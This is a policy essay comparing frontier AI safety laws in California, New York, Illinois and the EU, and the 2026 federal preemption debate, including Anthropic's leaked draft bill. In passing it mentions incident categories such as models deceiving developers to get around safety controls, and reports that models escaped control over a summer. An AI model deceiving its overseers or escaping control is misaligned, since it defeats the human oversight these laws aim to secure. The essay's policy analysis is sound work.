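Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require large AI developers to have a frontier safety framework. Dario Amodei had hoped for something like this in 2023, when he told the British summit that company policies could be a prototype for regulation. A developer that must publish a framework can't withdraw it when competition gets harder, but it may still be free to decide what the framework promises.

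### What the four sets of rules require

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime or escaped control.

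The framework has to explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights and how it uses outside testers. Most of these items were already in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the similar policies that other companies adopted later. The legislators acknowledged that major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice. They made the practice compulsory because some companies reported too little.

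New York's RAISE Act, finalized in March 2026, requires the same frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which uses that template and adds a yearly outside audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and independent experts wrote a code of practice explaining how. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show regulators in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation. Company frameworks had already covered most of these.

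| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | The same | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | Give regulators a framework and a report on each model; usually use outside testers |
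| Who checks | The attorney general | The attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | Independent auditors and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

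The EU code comes closest to the pause commitment that Anthropic gave up. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Each company sets its own standard for "acceptable" but must justify that standard to the AI Office, which can ask for more evidence.

### Do the laws demand more than companies already did?

The leading developers had to change little in what they publish. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and several rivals already followed. Under the law's newer duties, a developer must report a serious incident to California within 15 days, regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, and not punish safety staff who report a grave danger. New York allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York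 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The laws make more difference to companies that had been careless about their promises. California now requires a large developer to publish its test results by the day it releases a model. Google and xAI would probably be breaking the law if they released another model without a timely report, as they did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. This is a gain because it holds the slower companies to the better companies' usual practice.

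SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, but as far as is known it did not physically hurt anyone, so it is doubtful that the law's wording required OpenAI to report it.

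Late amendments made the law milder. According to the California Legislature's official list, they limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, made the internal risk assessments confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The bill still had a section on independent audits in August 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law has no such section.

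New York weakened its law in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments cut the fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million (AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*). They also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let a court decide whether a company should have withheld a model, a power no company had offered in its own framework.

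A $1 million fine for breaking a framework is too small to deter a leading developer and would hardly affect when it releases a new model. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year in early 2026, or more than $1 million an hour. At that revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about $420 million. State officials can also use broader laws, as California has done in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

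### A company's own promises as the legal standard

SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company writes that outside experts will spend thirty days trying to get weapons advice from each new model, while another promises "appropriate external testing". If both then allow twenty days, only the first has broken the law.

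xAI changed "would" to "may" in its framework a month before Newsom signed the law, which is only weak evidence that lawyers were preparing for enforcement. The compliance documents from Anthropic and OpenAI are more revealing. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for California's law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI published its own legal framework in May 2026.

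A company can therefore put its safest commitments in the document a court may enforce and its more ambitious ones in a document it can change freely. There is a good argument for this, since companies would probably write down fewer ambitions if each one became a legal duty. But it meant the law didn't protect the pause commitment when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Even if the commitment had been in the legal framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

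Illinois tried to strengthen enforcement by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to prove that their methods work.

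That may be too generous. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the auditors will confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". An auditor could discover that the first company in the example had cut its testing short, which an attorney general might never learn, but would find little to criticise at the second. Audits should make companies more honest about what they do, but they also make it riskier for companies to make precise promises. A legislature could correct this by setting minimum tests or by requiring auditors to name any promise that is too vague to check.

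Even so, the audit requirement is the clearest case of a state demanding more than company policies usually promise. Few of the larger developers had matched G42's promise of yearly audits. New York first passed a similar requirement but, the NYU center reports, quietly dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

### Who lobbied for what

Anthropic was the first leading developer to endorse SB 53, and its support helped legislators answer the claim that no serious AI company could accept the bill. It had been less enthusiastic about SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that would have required audits and let the state sue over unreasonable risks. In July 2024 it asked for a narrower bill, and after legislators accepted many of its changes, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed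 it.

OpenAI did not formally oppose SB 53. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or made a safety-testing agreement with the federal government. Google and OpenAI had urged the White House that spring to override state AI laws. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, lobbied against SB 53. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it, but it refused to sign the EU code, which it said went further than the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

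By 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic on some state laws. Both welcomed New York's law after it was amended, and the NYU center reports that neither belonged to the "fierce tech lobby" that fought the Illinois bill. Anthropic helped shape that bill. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audits and the protection of company secrets, partly to meet Anthropic's concerns, and moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028. Those changes could make the audits better as well as easier for companies to accept.

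The companies disagree more about having outsiders judge how dangerous their models are. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models' catastrophic risks every four months. This would be a much stronger check than an audit of whether a company kept its own promises. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal has put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI.

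The same companies and people connected with them also spent heavily on elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who want lighter regulation (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)). Leading the Future's donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Press reports said Meta planned to spend about $65 million more through its own groups, mainly on state races.

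Opponents of the state laws accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* quotes a leaked text from November 2025 that attributed such laws to a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Stigler's theory predicts that incumbents will ask for rules that keep small competitors out. But the main duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden Anthropic and barely affect start-ups, which weakens the complaint. Anthropic still benefits, because rivals of its own size must now pay for precautions that it was already taking, but the same requirement also spreads good practice.

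### One national rule or fifty

The federal government can override state laws, which is called preemption. A federal AI law could set minimum requirements and let states add stricter ones, or it could prohibit stricter ones, as the national organic rule did for certifiers. California and Illinois have set similar limits within their own borders by barring cities and counties from regulating frontier developers.

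Technology companies first asked for a federal block on state AI laws, with almost no federal rules in their place. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

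The main argument for a single rule is cost. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that depends on an assumed rise in AI use.

The argument is also weakest for frontier safety. Most of those 131 laws concern other subjects, and the three states that regulate catastrophic risks have closely copied one another's laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that these states have created "essentially a national framework" without Congress. Where their deadlines differ, a company can usually comply in all three by meeting the strictest.

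In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that would have set federal safety rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps run Public First, objected that the draft turned the states' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal proposal so far but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

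The sponsors narrowed the override and introduced the safety provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, but it would bar states from imposing new duties of the same kinds. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked senators for a federal minimum that states could exceed, safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

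### The bill Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had seemed to side with the coalition. In June it told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026)). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and many safety advocates thought it offered too little in return.

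Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

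Anthropic took those numbers from California law, which uses them to define the disasters that a company must plan for, however distant. The draft instead uses them to set how much danger the government must prove before it can stop a model. A developer could plan extensively for a disaster that officials could not yet prove was imminent.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The court would give no special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require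 the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. He thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

Commerce would also have no power to set safety standards later, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. The draft was worse than the organic ceiling in this respect, because USDA can raise the organic standard itself, as it did with the grazing rule. Hashim did credit Anthropic with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act's on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

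Anthropic had reasons to fear an unchecked power to block models after the June shutdown of its own models and the supply-chain dispute. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the need for a court by arguing that officials could abuse such a power. He also argued that the draft bill left states in charge of matters such as child protection and whistleblowers. But he admitted that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The new text would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

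Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied and argued that in an emergency the government should be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. He also thought that a company which circulates a bill tells legislators what it would settle for. Amodei later said that congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task and that he had not read the draft (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)).

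His account makes it less likely that the draft was a deliberate attempt to weaken the law. The episode is still worrying, because legislators were treating the draft as the considered view of the most safety-conscious large developer. If a company with that reputation accepts a limit on how strict the law can be, a legislator who asks for stricter rules can look unreasonable. This time the leak let other safety advocates object before the draft became the starting point for a law.

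### Bills that leave state laws standing

On 19 November Trahan announced that her revised FRONTIER Act would set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in force. The coalition had asked for this two months earlier, and AI safety had become a much more popular cause because models had escaped over the summer. Two more proposals in early December would also leave stronger state laws in force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

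| Proposal in 2026 | Who would examine models | Effect on state frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft (June) | Independent organisations | Overrides them for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Independent auditors | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Registered evaluators who certify themselves | Overrides them and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
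| Revised FRONTIER Act (November) | Independent organisations | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Independent organisations | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (December) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Leaves stronger laws in place |

All three of the latest proposals would let the government block a dangerous model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards before a company uses them, even internally, and would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. Amodei has asked the industry to limit that pace together, and the act would let officials require it of all developers, including careless ones.

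None of these bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Trump would still have to sign any bill, and in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House has since become more demanding about audits. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. A president can drop that demand without Congress, but Illinois would have to repeal its law to end its requirement.
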